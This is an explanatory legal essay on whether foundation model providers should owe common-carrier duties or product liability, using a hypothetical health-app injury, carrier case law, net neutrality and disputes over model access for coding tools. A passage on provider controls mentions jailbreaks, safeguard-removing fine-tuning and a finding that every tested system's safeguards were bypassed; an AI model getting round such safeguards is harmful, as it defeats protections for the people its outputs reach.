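# Should Foundation Model Providers Have the Duties of Common Carriers or of Product Makers?

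## Model providers, their customers and the legal roles at issue

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop these models and sell access to them, and thousands of other businesses use them to build products such as coding assistants, legal research tools and customer-service agents. A model's provider is the company that develops it and releases it or sells access to it. A deployer is a business or person that builds the model into an application or uses it in its own work.

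Under this arrangement, a deployer's product may injure someone, and a court must then decide how much of the loss, if any, the provider should bear. A provider may also refuse to sell to a business that needs its model, and the business will want to know whether the law allows that. Neither question is settled. American courts began to hear the first major batch of injury suits over foundation models only in the last few years, as the Yale legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Meanwhile, lawyers compare providers to older kinds of business. A provider might resemble a railway or telephone company, which must serve everyone. It might resemble an online service that the law shields from claims over what its users post, or a manufacturer that pays for injuries from defective goods. Or it might need no special category and owe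 the reasonable care that everyone owes.

### One question, followed down the supply chain

Suppose a firm of six people sells a health-advice application. It pays a provider for the model, adds its own instructions and sells the product under its own name. A woman who takes a prescription muscle relaxant asks the application whether she can also take an allergy tablet before she drives to work. The tablet is an older, sedating type, but the application replies that the combination is safe. She falls asleep at the wheel, breaks her wrist and knocks down a cyclist.

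Several companies handled her question before the answer came back. It went first to the firm's software, which added a system prompt (standing instructions about how the model should behave) and sent the whole text to the provider through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The provider ran the model on specialised chips, probably in a cloud company's data centre. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a policy proposal from Vanderbilt University, describes this arrangement as a stack of four layers (chips, cloud computing, models and applications), each of which generally depends on the ones below. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of stakeholders in these chains, reports that nearly all AI deployments rely on Amazon, Microsoft, Google and similar firms for computing, storage and network capacity.

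Real supply chains are often messier. Specialist firms may label the data, fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrower set of examples) or monitor it on someone else's behalf. One company may also fill several roles. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each design chips, rent out computing power, offer models and control applications that use those models.

The cyclist is at the far end of the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls such a person the recipient, someone who experiences what the AI does but had no part in producing it. She has no contract with anyone in the chain and hasn't accepted anyone's terms of service.

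Each party in the chain knows different things. The provider knows the model's limits and its recorded failures, which may include inventing facts about drug interactions, but it may not know that a particular firm is offering the model to patients. The firm knows its product and its customers, but deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than the companies that supply them. Only the woman knows that she is about to drive. The cloud company can see how much computing its customer uses but usually has little reason to know what anyone asked.

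Reed and colleagues explain why warnings about risks are not always passed along the supply chain. Companies keep knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons, and sometimes the party that created a risk has not noticed it. Other risks arise only when components are combined. For example, a model that is cautious under its default instructions may stop being cautious when a system prompt calls for short, reassuring answers. Reed and colleagues conclude that placing every obligation on one party would make it liable for things it does not know about or control. They would keep the business that deploys the AI mainly responsible, and make developers and integrators answerable for the risks they shape. Microsoft, which sells both cloud computing and AI models, funded the work. Dividing responsibility also carries a risk. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises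 interviews with engineers by the researchers Widder and Nafus, which suggest that people in a modular chain take responsibility for the components they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere.

The names of the roles vary between laws. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers of those systems. Under the Act, the six-person firm would be the provider of a system, and a clinic that used its application would be the deployer. In the more common sense given earlier, the firm is a deployer and only the company behind the model is a provider.

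### Access through an API, or a copy of the model

How much a provider can see and do depends largely on how it releases the model. Under API access, the model stays on computers that the provider runs or rents. The deployer sends and receives text but has no access to the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's output. It can still customise the model a good deal by writing the system prompt and, with many providers, fine-tuning a derivative copy. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) treats this fine-tuning as joint production, because the provider supplies the base model and computing while the deployer supplies specialised data and expertise.

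The provider keeps control of the model throughout, and Ramakrishnan lists ways it can use that control. It can log use and look for suspicious patterns, require proof of age or profession for certain capabilities, and train the model to decline some requests. It can watch for "jailbreaks", which are prompts crafted to get round the safeguards, and for customers who try to fine-tune the safeguards away. It can also correct newly discovered flaws for everyone and suspend a deployer or user. None of these measures works perfectly. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose 2025 report Ramakrishnan cites, found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested, although the best-protected models took more time and more sophisticated attacks.

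Developers may not know in advance how deployers will use their models, but a provider that serves its model through an API could find out that a customer is using it to answer medication questions all day, because every question passes through the provider's machines. Whether the provider should look is a legal question that technical limits don't settle.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download, run and alter without involving the provider. Had the six-person firm built on such a model, it could have used its own computers or rented ones, and the provider might never have learned that the firm existed. The provider would have had no log of the woman's question and no account to suspend. If it later found that the model mishandled sedatives, it could publish a corrected version but could not make the firm install it. A person with modest technical skill can also fine-tune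 the safeguards out of a downloaded model. Ramakrishnan describes open release as irreversible for that reason, because the provider hands over every capability, including those that nobody has yet discovered how to draw out. Some providers attach licence terms to their weights, which give them grounds for complaint after a breach but no means of shutting the model off.

Open release also has advantages. Independent researchers can examine a model's internals, which they generally cannot do through an API, and a deployer that holds its own copy does not have to worry that the provider will cut off its access.

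Some arrangements fall in between. Under structured access, a provider gives trusted parties more access than it gives the public. In 2026 Anthropic released one powerful model to selected organisations, including custodians of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. A provider may also give a single customer a copy of the weights under contract. A deployer with enough access may change a model so much that the deployer begins to look like the maker of something new. Lawyers call a change a substantial modification if it is large enough to shift a maker's legal responsibility. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that under the EU's AI Act, a downstream party that substantially modifies an AI system classed as high-risk becomes its provider.

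### What the contracts settle

Providers use their terms to shift responsibility towards the people who use their models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers developers who use its API, customers who reach its Claude models through a cloud company, and the end users of products built on them. If a product recommends medication or advises on side effects, Anthropic requires a qualified person to meaningfully review the advice before it reaches anyone who might rely on it. That person stays responsible for its accuracy, and the recipient must be told that AI helped produce it. Anthropic may warn a customer it suspects of a violation, or slow, suspend or end the customer's access. The six-person firm would have broken these terms if it had built on Claude and sent answers to users without review by a pharmacist or doctor.

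A 2025 case gives some idea of how a provider responds when health advice goes wrong. A 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations caused by bromide poisoning. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that when a reporter asked OpenAI about the case, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* notes that the doctors who reported the case could not verify what ChatGPT had told him, so the case proves less than the headlines implied. He was also using OpenAI's own application, so no separate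 deployer was involved.

Terms of this kind can allocate losses between a provider and a deployer. They do not bind the cyclist, who never agreed to them, so her claim depends on the general law.

### Two questions inside the word "carrier"

A common carrier is a business that the law requires to serve all comers on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. People who propose to treat model providers as carriers may be asking either of two questions. The first is whom a provider must serve. If it sells its own health application, may it refuse to supply the six-person firm, or charge the firm more than others? The second is what harm a provider is liable for. Should the cyclist be able to recover damages from the provider, or did it merely carry words between the firm and the woman?

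Ramzanali and Rajan propose an equal-access duty, which they call neutrality, to govern whom a provider must serve. A provider that offers an API could not unreasonably or unjustly discriminate among similar customers in access, speed, price or quality. It could still sell different tiers of service and turn customers away for reasons such as unlawful activity or misuse that creates fraud or security risks. Such a rule would help the firm get its model, but it would not decide who pays the cyclist. Conversely, people who call a provider a mere conduit are usually arguing that it should not be held responsible for what passes through it, and they can argue this without taking a view on whether it may choose its customers.

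For what a provider must answer depends on the liability rule, and the main candidates differ in what an injured person has to prove.

Negligence is failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm to others. The injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it failed to act as a reasonable party would have, and that this failure caused the injury. The cyclist's lawyer would ask how the provider had tested the model on drug questions, what it had learned and what a careful company would have changed. If the provider had taken reasonable care, the cyclist's claim against it would fail even though the advice was wrong. The claim might also fail if better testing would have missed the error. Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only form of injury liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Negligence law mainly protects against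 physical harm, and covers purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances.

Under strict liability, the cyclist would have to prove causation but not carelessness, so the provider could be liable even if it had tested the model as well as anyone knew how. It then matters a great deal how far up the supply chain the rule extends. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that obtains a copy of a model's weights and carelessly fine-tunes the model to diagnose rare diseases. A completely general rule of strict liability would make the original developer liable for a wrong diagnosis as well, even though the university made the mistake.

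Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers legally responsible for harm caused by defective products. Only some of its rules are strict, although it is often classed as a form of strict liability. Others are close to negligence, particularly several of the rules for design defects, which are flaws in how the maker designed the product. The cyclist would have to establish a defect, so one wrong answer might not be enough. She would also have to show that someone had sold or distributed a product, and American law has not settled whether a model is one. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further, extending strict liability to the makers of defective software and components. Separate rules may apply to a component supplier, a firm whose part or material goes into a product that another firm finishes. The provider in the example looks much like a component supplier.

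The table compares these rules with the carrier's duty and with intermediary immunity, which protects a service from legal claims over its users' content or acts.

| Role | Whom must it serve? | For what must it answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Common carrier | All comers, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms | The duty to serve does not settle this; separate rules do, and they have varied with what the carrier carries |
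| Shielded intermediary | Customers of its choice | Its own content and acts, but not those of its users |
| Product maker | Customers of its choice | Harm from defects in what it sells or distributes, in some cases without proof of carelessness |
| Actor owing reasonable care | Customers of its choice | Harm that its own lack of reasonable care causes |

"Customers of its choice" is subject to general law, such as the rules against race discrimination and the abuse of monopoly power.

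Since the columns are independent, a legislature could combine answers from different rows. It could require providers to supply all similar deployers on equal terms and also hold them liable for harm from defective models. Railways, for example, have long been required to accept passengers and been liable for careless driving. Liability rules can also be combined. Ramakrishnan argues that product liability could only supplement negligence for AI, because it does not cover harm from stolen models or models that a developer uses only internally. The law could also apply product liability to the provider and a duty of reasonable care to the firm that wrote the system prompt. It could add advance regulation to any of these rules, meaning duties such as testing, reporting or licensing that apply before any harm occurs.

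Some combinations do conflict. A court cannot shield the provider from the cyclist's claim over the sedative advice and also hold it liable for that advice as a defect. Other pairs are compatible in principle but hard to apply together. Suppose the provider had learned, when the six-person firm applied for access, that no clinician would check the answers. Reasonable care might have required it to refuse or to insist on conditions. An equal-access duty would have required it to supply the firm as it supplied others, unless the law accepted the missing clinician as a reason for different treatment.

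## What common carriers have owed their customers

Common carriage is a group of separate duties. Carriers have had to accept customers, charge them fairly and take care of what customers hand over, but judges and legislatures imposed these duties on different businesses at different times. A telegraph company, for instance, had to take everybody's messages but owed very little if it garbled them. Anyone who proposes to treat model providers as carriers therefore has to say which of these duties the providers should owe.

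### Serving all comers at a fair price

The duty to serve once covered many English trades besides transport. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, traced its history in *The Bailee at Common Law*, a lecture he published in 1881. Anyone who practised a "common" calling, meaning one open to the public, had to do the work on demand and with skill. A customer could sue a common farrier who refused to shoe a horse on reasonable request. In 1701 the English chief justice, John Holt, stated the general principle that a man who takes up a public employment must serve the public as far as that employment extends.

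Sir Matthew Hale, an earlier chief justice, wrote that a ferry should run at due times, keep its boat in order and take only a reasonable toll. Innkeepers had to take in travellers, but Chief Justice Comegys of Delaware told a jury in 1886 that this duty did not extend to boarders or residents.

A carrier of goods could likewise refuse some business. The New York Court of Appeals wrote in 1854 that a carrier was liable if it turned goods away "without a sufficient excuse", and that it could charge only a reasonable price. In *Hannibal Railroad v. Swift* (1870), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a carrier with a good reason to refuse passengers or their baggage had to insist on that reason at the time to avoid responsibility for them. It also held that a carrier's obligations came from the public nature of its work, not from its contract, although a contract could modify them.

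A price can be reasonable without being the same for every customer, and this difference mattered once railroads had spread across the United States. The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*, which reprints the statute with a short history, explains that railroads competed for long journeys but not for short ones. They also gave large shippers rebates that farmers with small loads could not get. Congress responded in 1887 by requiring "reasonable and just" charges and banning unjust discrimination, which it defined as charging one customer more than another for a like service, at the same time, for the same kind of traffic and under substantially similar circumstances. Railroads also had to publish their rates and give ten days' notice before raising them. A railroad that broke the rules owed the injured customer full damages and a reasonable lawyer's fee.

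Congress required railroads to exchange traffic with connecting lines on equal terms, but did not require them to let competing carriers use their tracks or terminals. The National Archives says the law was not very effective in practice, and that deciding which rates were discriminatory was technically and politically difficult. An equal-access duty for AI models would raise the same difficulty, since two deployers seldom send the same volume or kind of requests.

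### Paying for lost goods and injured passengers

The law made common carriers responsible for nearly all loss of or damage to the goods they carried, although people sometimes use "carrier" to mean a business that bears no such responsibility. In *Coggs v. Bernard* (1703), Holt wrote that the law holds a carrier of goods responsible "against all events but acts of God and the enemies of the king". He did not need this rule to decide the case, because the defendant was not a common carrier, just a man who had damaged someone's goods while moving them. Later courts adopted the rule anyway, so a carrier had to pay for goods lost to ordinary thieves, however well it had guarded them.

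Judges gave several reasons for such a harsh rule. A carrier was alone with the goods and could arrange with thieves to lose them. The owner, who was elsewhere, would struggle to prove this or even carelessness. Lord Mansfield, a later chief justice, said the rule spared courts from going into circumstances that nobody could unravel. In *Railroad Company v. Lockwood* (1873), the U.S. Supreme Court added that a carrier that pays for every loss has the strongest motive to be careful.

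Holmes thought judges had come up with these reasons after the rule already existed. On his account, early English law made anyone holding another person's goods liable if they were stolen, because only the person in possession could pursue the thief. The law later gave owners their own claim against the thief and relaxed the rule for most people who looked after goods, but kept it for carriers.

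The rule survived in the Carmack Amendment of 1906, which makes carriers liable for loss or damage to goods they carry between states. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Missouri Pacific Railroad Co. v. Elmore & Stahl* (1964) shows how strict the rule can be. A shipper sent 640 crates of honeydew melons from Texas to Chicago, where they arrived spoiled. The jury found that the melons had been sound at the start and that the railroads had handled them without negligence. Missouri Pacific still had to pay. To avoid liability, it also had to prove that the damage was due to one of five causes: an act of God, a public enemy, the shipper, a public authority, or the nature of the goods. It could not prove that the melons had rotted on their own.

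The railroad argued that a fruit shipper knows its own fruit best. The Court replied that a railroad can inspect goods when it accepts them, and that afterwards only the railroad is in a position to learn what damaged them. Two justices dissented, partly because the shipper had chosen a contract that limited the carrier's liability over one with full liability at a 10% higher rate.

Carriers had long tried to reduce their liability by contract, and *Lockwood* limited how far they could go. Lockwood, a cattle dealer, was injured while accompanying his animals by train from Buffalo to Albany. He had signed a form that put all the risk on him. He could in theory have refused and paid the full tariff, but it was about three times the usual price and no dealer ever paid it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a carrier could exclude liability for pure accidents but not for its own negligence or that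 of its employees. The Court reasoned that a customer who was "only one individual of a million" could not bargain with the railroad, and that a few powerful corporations controlled most of the trade. A court that treated model providers as carriers could use the same reasoning against terms that make a deployer bear the cost of the provider's negligence.

The strict rule for goods did not cover people. In *Boyce v. Anderson* (1829), a slaveholder sued the owners of a steamboat after four enslaved people drowned when its small boat overturned. The U.S. Supreme Court refused his request to apply the law of freight, because a carrier does not have the absolute control over human beings that it has over packages. Carriers owed passengers very great care rather than a guarantee of safety. In *Stokes v. Saltonstall* (1839), a stagecoach case, the Court said that a carrier must bring its passengers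 safely through as far as human care and foresight can go. If a passenger who had not been careless was hurt, courts presumed that the carrier had been negligent until it showed otherwise.

All these rules protected the carrier's own customers. A stranger hit by a train at a crossing had to prove ordinary negligence. The cyclist knocked down by the drowsy driver is in a similar position. She was not the model provider's customer, so even the strictest carrier duties would not obviously help her.

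### Garbled telegrams, libels and blackouts

Courts were more lenient about messages than about goods. In *Primrose v. Western Union Telegraph* (1894), a customer sued over an error in a coded telegram. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that telegraph companies had to serve all customers alike, but it would not make them insurers. A carrier can ask what a parcel is worth and set its price accordingly, but a message has no value of its own, and often only the sender knows how much depends on it. Operators also had to translate messages into electrical signals, which made mistakes likely.

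Telegraph companies were therefore liable for negligence, and they could limit even that liability. A customer could pay 50% more to have the message sent back to the starting office for checking. Customers who chose the cheaper service could recover only the price of the telegram, unless the company had committed wilful misconduct or gross negligence. Some state judges expected more of the companies. In *Tyler, Ullman & Co. v. Western Union Telegraph Co.* (1871), the Illinois Supreme Court called a telegraph company a servant of the public and held it responsible for transmitting messages correctly.

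The U.S. Supreme Court gave a different reason for limiting liability in *Western Union Telegraph Company v. Esteve Brothers & Company* (1921). An error on Western Union's lines had turned an order to sell 200 bales of cotton into one to sell 2,000, and the cotton firm lost $31,095. Western Union said that it owed $4.65, its share of the fee, and the Court agreed. Congress had brought telegraph companies under the Interstate Commerce Act in 1910, and Justice Brandeis reasoned that a company bound to treat its customers equally could not owe one of them more than the others for the same price. He held that the limit applied even though the firm had not known about it.

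In that case a duty of equal treatment helped the company and hurt the injured customer. If a legislature gave model providers a similar duty, with published and regulated rates, it would need to say whether a limit on damages could be part of the rate.

Libel raised another problem, because the harm came from what the sender had written, not from a mistake in sending it. American courts generally excused a telegraph company that passed on a libel unless the employees who handled it knew, or had reason to know, that the sender was acting wrongfully. The company had a duty to accept messages, and its clerks processed them quickly and in large numbers. If it had been liable for every libel, the clerks would have had to act as censors. Telephone companies had an even stronger defence, since no employee handled the words. In *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co.* (1974), a man used rented telephone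 equipment to play recorded attacks on a bishop to anyone who called. New York's highest court held that the telephone company had not published them.

The same court limited utilities' liability to keep it manageable. During New York City's blackout of 1977, a 77-year-old tenant named Julius Strauss fell on the dark basement stairs of his building. Con Edison supplied electricity to his flat under a contract with him, but to the stairs under a contract with his landlord. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985) the court dismissed his claim against Con Edison, even though a jury in an earlier case had found the company grossly negligent. A blackout can injure vast numbers of people at once, and the judges thought that foreseeable injury alone was too broad a basis for liability. A dissenting judge objected that nobody had shown such claims would ruin the company.

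Strauss fell because a service stopped. The nearest AI equivalent is an outage, perhaps at a hospital whose software depends on a provider's model, whereas the cyclist's injury began with something the model produced. A provider could still use the court's reasoning, because a flawed update to a popular model may affect thousands of applications on the same day.

### The dispute over broadband

In 2003 the legal scholar Tim Wu proposed a rule for internet access that he called network neutrality. Cable and telephone companies were restricting what their broadband customers could do, for example by forbidding them to run servers at home. Wu's rule would have let the companies manage their local networks but barred them from discriminating among applications. Ramzanali and Rajan modeled their neutrality rule for AI on his proposal.

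The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could adopt such a rule only if broadband counted as a telecommunications service rather than an information service, two terms that Congress defined in 1996. A telecommunications service transmits information of the user's choosing without changing its form or content. An information service offers a capability for generating, storing, transforming or retrieving information. Of the two, only a telecommunications service makes the company that sells it a common carrier under Title II of the Communications Act of 1934.

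The FCC classified cable broadband as an information service in 2002. In 2010 it banned blocking and unreasonable discrimination anyway, but a federal appeals court struck down the bans in 2014 because they imposed a carrier's duties on companies that the FCC had not classified as carriers. The FCC then reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, reversed that decision in 2017 and restored it in April 2024. The 2024 order applied only part of common carriage. It banned blocking or slowing lawful traffic and selling priority, but it did not set prices or make broadband companies liable for harmful material that their customers sent.

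Some opponents thought even this part was a poor fit. While the FCC's order was still a proposal, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, published *Should Internet Platforms Be Classified as Common Carriers?* (2024). The post argued that if online platforms had the same duties, they could no longer play down lawful but distasteful posts, and paid advertising would be in doubt because it depends on treating some content better than the rest. It concluded that rules developed in the 1930s suited neither platforms nor broadband companies. Its examples are stronger evidence against applying those rules to platforms, whose business includes ranking content, than against applying them to companies that sell a connection.

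The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the 2024 order aside in January 2025. The Supreme Court had ruled six months earlier that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The Sixth Circuit therefore interpreted the definitions itself and concluded that broadband is an information service. The advocacy groups that had defended the order chose not to take the case to the Supreme Court.

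Net neutrality rules now exist only in state law. California's 2018 statute bans blocking, slowing and paid priority, and it survived a challenge in another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, in 2022. Washington has a similar law. Several other states impose neutrality only on companies that sell to state agencies or receive state funds.

Under the Sixth Circuit's reading, a connection that fetches web pages is an information service, so a foundation model, which generates and transforms text, almost certainly is one too. The FCC could not make providers into carriers by reclassifying them, so Congress or a state legislature would have to pass a new law.

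### How well model providers fit the conditions

The reasons for imposing common carrier duties have changed over time. The farrier owed service because he had offered it to the public, whether or not he had competitors. By 1873 judges were also citing the railroads' power over their customers as a reason. Holmes warned against applying a reason from one business to another just because the two share a name. A railroad may have a private individual at its mercy, he wrote, but it doesn't follow that a public cab does, even if lawyers call both common carriers.

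Providers generally offer their models to the public. A deployer can usually open an account, accept the standard terms and start sending requests. The exceptions are models released only to selected organisations, and *Lockwood* suggests how a court might treat them. In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court imagined a boat that regularly carried farm produce and agreed, as a favour, to take a keg of coins. Its owner would be a common carrier for the produce but a private carrier for the coins. Similarly, a provider might be a common carrier for its general API but not for a restricted model.

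Necessity and market power are harder to judge. Ramzanali and Rajan report that about half of the companies in two recent intakes at Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, were building AI applications, mostly on foundation models. They also cite figures from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. By those figures, Anthropic received 40% of spending on model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The market is concentrated, but its leaders change, and OpenAI's share was about half at the end of 2023. Unlike a farmer with only one railroad nearby, a deployer that loses its supplier can often switch to another or run an open-weight model, though this takes engineering work and may reduce quality. Ramzanali and Rajan respond that a provider with the best model for only a few months can still exploit the businesses that need it during that time.

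In *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* (2024), Lawrence, then policy director of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, is more hopeful about competition between providers. He points out that telephone networks also cost billions of dollars to build, yet several compete in the American mobile market. He worries that a provider could use its model to control the applications built on it, as the telephone monopoly AT&T once controlled equipment. In 1982 AT&T's local telephone companies bought 92% of their equipment from its manufacturing arm. In 1986, after the government had broken up the company, the figure was 58%. This history better supports stopping providers from favouring their own applications than giving them all of a carrier's duties.

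Providers do not meet the condition that a carrier has no say over content. Lawrence describes telephone networks as passive pipes, whereas a model itself produces content in response to users' requests. Providers also train their models to refuse some requests and to answer others in a particular way. The defence that protected telegraph and telephone companies from libel claims fits the advice about the allergy tablet badly, because no customer wrote that advice.

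The strict rule for goods is also hard to apply to a model. The melon shipper could prove its case by showing that the fruit was sound when it left Texas and spoiled when it reached Chicago. A court can't make that comparison when someone asks a model about an allergy tablet, because the model returns an answer, not the question it was given. The court would have to decide what a good answer would have been. The reason for the rule is easier to apply. Under API access, the provider runs the model and can keep records of what it did, while the driver and the cyclist have little more than the answer on her phone.

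## The case for requiring equal access to models

Most people who want to apply carrier law to AI want only one of its duties, the equal treatment of customers. They argue that a provider that also sells applications has a reason to hold back rival applications, and that a business that depends on the provider's model can do little about it. Ramzanali and Rajan have the most detailed proposal. Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a broader case that covers chips through applications. Ramzanali and Wheeler's *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026) presents the argument to a general audience. Wheeler chaired the FCC when it adopted its 2015 net neutrality rules.

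### From training costs to a motive to discriminate

The argument starts from the fact that a provider spends a great deal on training a model before earning anything from it, while each further answer costs little. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each answer a tenth of a cent. One provider that supplies a trillion answers spends $2 billion, or 0.2 cents an answer. If two providers each train a model and split the customers, they spend $3 billion in total, or 0.3 cents an answer. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning is a natural monopoly, and Narechania and Sitaraman build on that work.

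Scarce training data and specialised chips also keep newcomers out. In a 2023 Brookings Institution paper cited by Ramzanali and Rajan, Vipra and Korinek saw a "strong tendency towards market concentration" in foundation models.

This reasoning supports the prediction of a few providers better than the prediction of one. Models differ in what they do well, so a buyer may want several. A provider must also pay for training again with each new generation, which gives its rivals another chance to catch up. But the fixed costs remain high. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report on business spending, estimates that deployed AI brought in $1.70 for every dollar spent developing models.

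Having few suppliers is a bigger problem for a deployer when its supplier is also its competitor. Anthropic sells access to Claude and also markets its own coding agent, Claude Code. Google has put its Gemini models into search, Gmail and Maps. OpenAI has been buying application developers in coding, personal finance and health technology, so the six-person firm with the health-advice application could find that its supplier owned a rival. Investments have a similar effect. OpenAI's Startup Fund invested in Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, and Ramzanali and Rajan point out that no law stops OpenAI from favouring Harvey over other legal start-ups.

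A provider in this position could charge a rival application more, delay its access to new models or stop supplying it. It could also slow the rival's service, which would be harder to detect. But the provider earns fees from every application it supplies, so it gains by cutting one off only if enough of that application's users move to the provider's own product, or if it has some other reason to want the rival weaker.

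### Windsurf and Cursor

Windsurf sold a coding agent, a program that writes and edits software on request. By April 2025 it had annualised revenue of $100 million, and it recommended Claude to its users. That month OpenAI began talks to buy the company for about $3 billion, and on 5 May the press reported a deal.

When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models later in May, Windsurf did not get direct access, although its competitors Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to, according to The American Bazaar. At the start of June, Anthropic also withdrew most of Windsurf's capacity for older Claude models. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) puts the notice at less than a week. Windsurf said it had been willing to keep paying. It could buy some Claude capacity through other companies, but not enough, so free and trial users could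 use those models only with their own Anthropic accounts. Some users left for competitors.

Anthropic gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. On 5 June Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told a TechCrunch conference that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Ramzanali and Rajan suggest that Anthropic had a further incentive because Windsurf competed with Claude Code. That is plausible, but Cursor also competed with Claude Code and kept its access.

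OpenAI never completed the purchase. In July Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, which makes Devin, bought the rest of the company. By November Windsurf's users could again choose Claude.

In January 2026 Anthropic went further down the supply chain by cutting off xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose engineers had been using Claude through Cursor. They found that Claude no longer responded, although Anthropic continued to supply Cursor, its direct customer. VentureBeat quoted a memo in which xAI co-founder Tony Wu told staff that Cursor had described this as a new policy towards all of Anthropic's major competitors. People familiar with the matter said Anthropic was enforcing its commercial terms.

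SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, then bought Cursor in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, with 12 November as the proposed last day. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explained that the company could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) identifies the main risk as distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Musk had acknowledged under oath that xAI did this with OpenAI's models, but nobody had accused Cursor of it. The withdrawal also helped Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, by weakening a competitor.

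Anthropic, which had dropped Windsurf in a similar situation, kept supplying Cursor. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026) reports that an Anthropic co-founder promised more computing for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic buys computing from SpaceX, and IDC infers that this influenced its decision to keep supplying Cursor. Anthropic has not explained the decision.

These cases only partly match the fear behind the proposal, which is that a provider will cut off an independent start-up simply for doing too well. In each case, the provider acted against a rival model company that owned the coding tool, was about to own it or employed the people using it. The cases do show how little protection a deployer has. Windsurf lost most of its supply in days because of an expected sale that never took place.

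### The proposed rule

Ramzanali and Rajan attach a draft statute to their proposal. Its general rule, modelled on the Communications Act of 1934, protects "similarly situated" customers. The rule covers price, speed, discounts, trials, usage limits, reliability and which versions of a model a customer can use. It applies equally to customers that the provider owns, invests in or partners with.

The draft also bans some specific practices. A provider could not:

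- bundle access to a model with a product that the model does not need;
- favour its affiliates when computing or other resources are scarce;
- charge customers for switching to another model or for using several at once;
- use private business information from a customer's application to compete with it;
- make access to its products depend on any of these practices.

Providers would have to publish their prices, their policies on refusing service and their rules for giving some customers priority. They could still lawfully charge tiered prices and refuse service over misuse or security risks. The draft covers only access and does not grant immunity for harm.

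*Net Neutrality for AI*, a short version of the proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, says the rule would have stopped Anthropic from restricting Windsurf over the reported sale. The draft's wording leaves more room for argument. Anthropic could reply that a company about to join OpenAI was not "similarly situated" to Cursor. OpenAI could call its fear of distillation a reasonable ground for treating Cursor differently, since the draft does not mention distillation. A regulator would also struggle to compare an outside customer with the provider's own product. Anthropic does not sell Claude to Claude Code at the published price, so the regulator would have to work out what Anthropic in effect charges itself.

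The draft would cover many more companies than the ones that prompted it. It defines a foundation model as almost any AI component that produces outputs from inputs, with no threshold for size or market share. A three-person firm selling a spam filter might have to comply, even though the argument for the rule depends on market power that such a firm lacks.

Ramzanali and Rajan describe four routes to neutrality. Congress could pass a statute, which they prefer because it would cover the whole sector. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could write a rule under its power over unfair methods of competition, though Ramzanali and Rajan expect companies to challenge it in court. Courts could order neutrality as a remedy in antitrust cases. Providers could also adopt it voluntarily, but they have little reason to without political pressure. State legislatures might act too, as California did on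 net neutrality. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act already bans some large platforms from favouring their own products, but Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission decided against extending it to generative AI.

Some writers would go further and treat providers as public utilities. Narechania and Sitaraman include among their tools rate regulation, public alternatives and structural separation, which would bar model suppliers from also owning applications. Under the neutrality draft, by contrast, a provider could charge any price, as long as similar customers paid the same.

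Rate regulation would be hard to carry out while prices are changing so fast. Developers use OpenRouter to buy access to many companies' models. Its paying users' average price per token, the unit of text by which providers bill, fell 83% between early January and mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). Part of that fall may reflect users moving to cheaper models, but a price cap that took a year to approve could still easily end up above the market price. Separation would avoid the need to set prices and would remove the motive to discriminate. However, it would prevent providers from designing a model and an application together, which IDC thinks can make both work better.

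### Whether anyone has a monopoly

The most cited figures on market share come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. For the firm's 2025 survey, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) questioned 495 American decision-makers, weighted their answers by the size of each business and checked the results against public accounts. They put spending on model APIs at $12.5 billion and all business spending on generative AI at $37 billion. Ramzanali and Rajan mistakenly give the larger figure for the API market.

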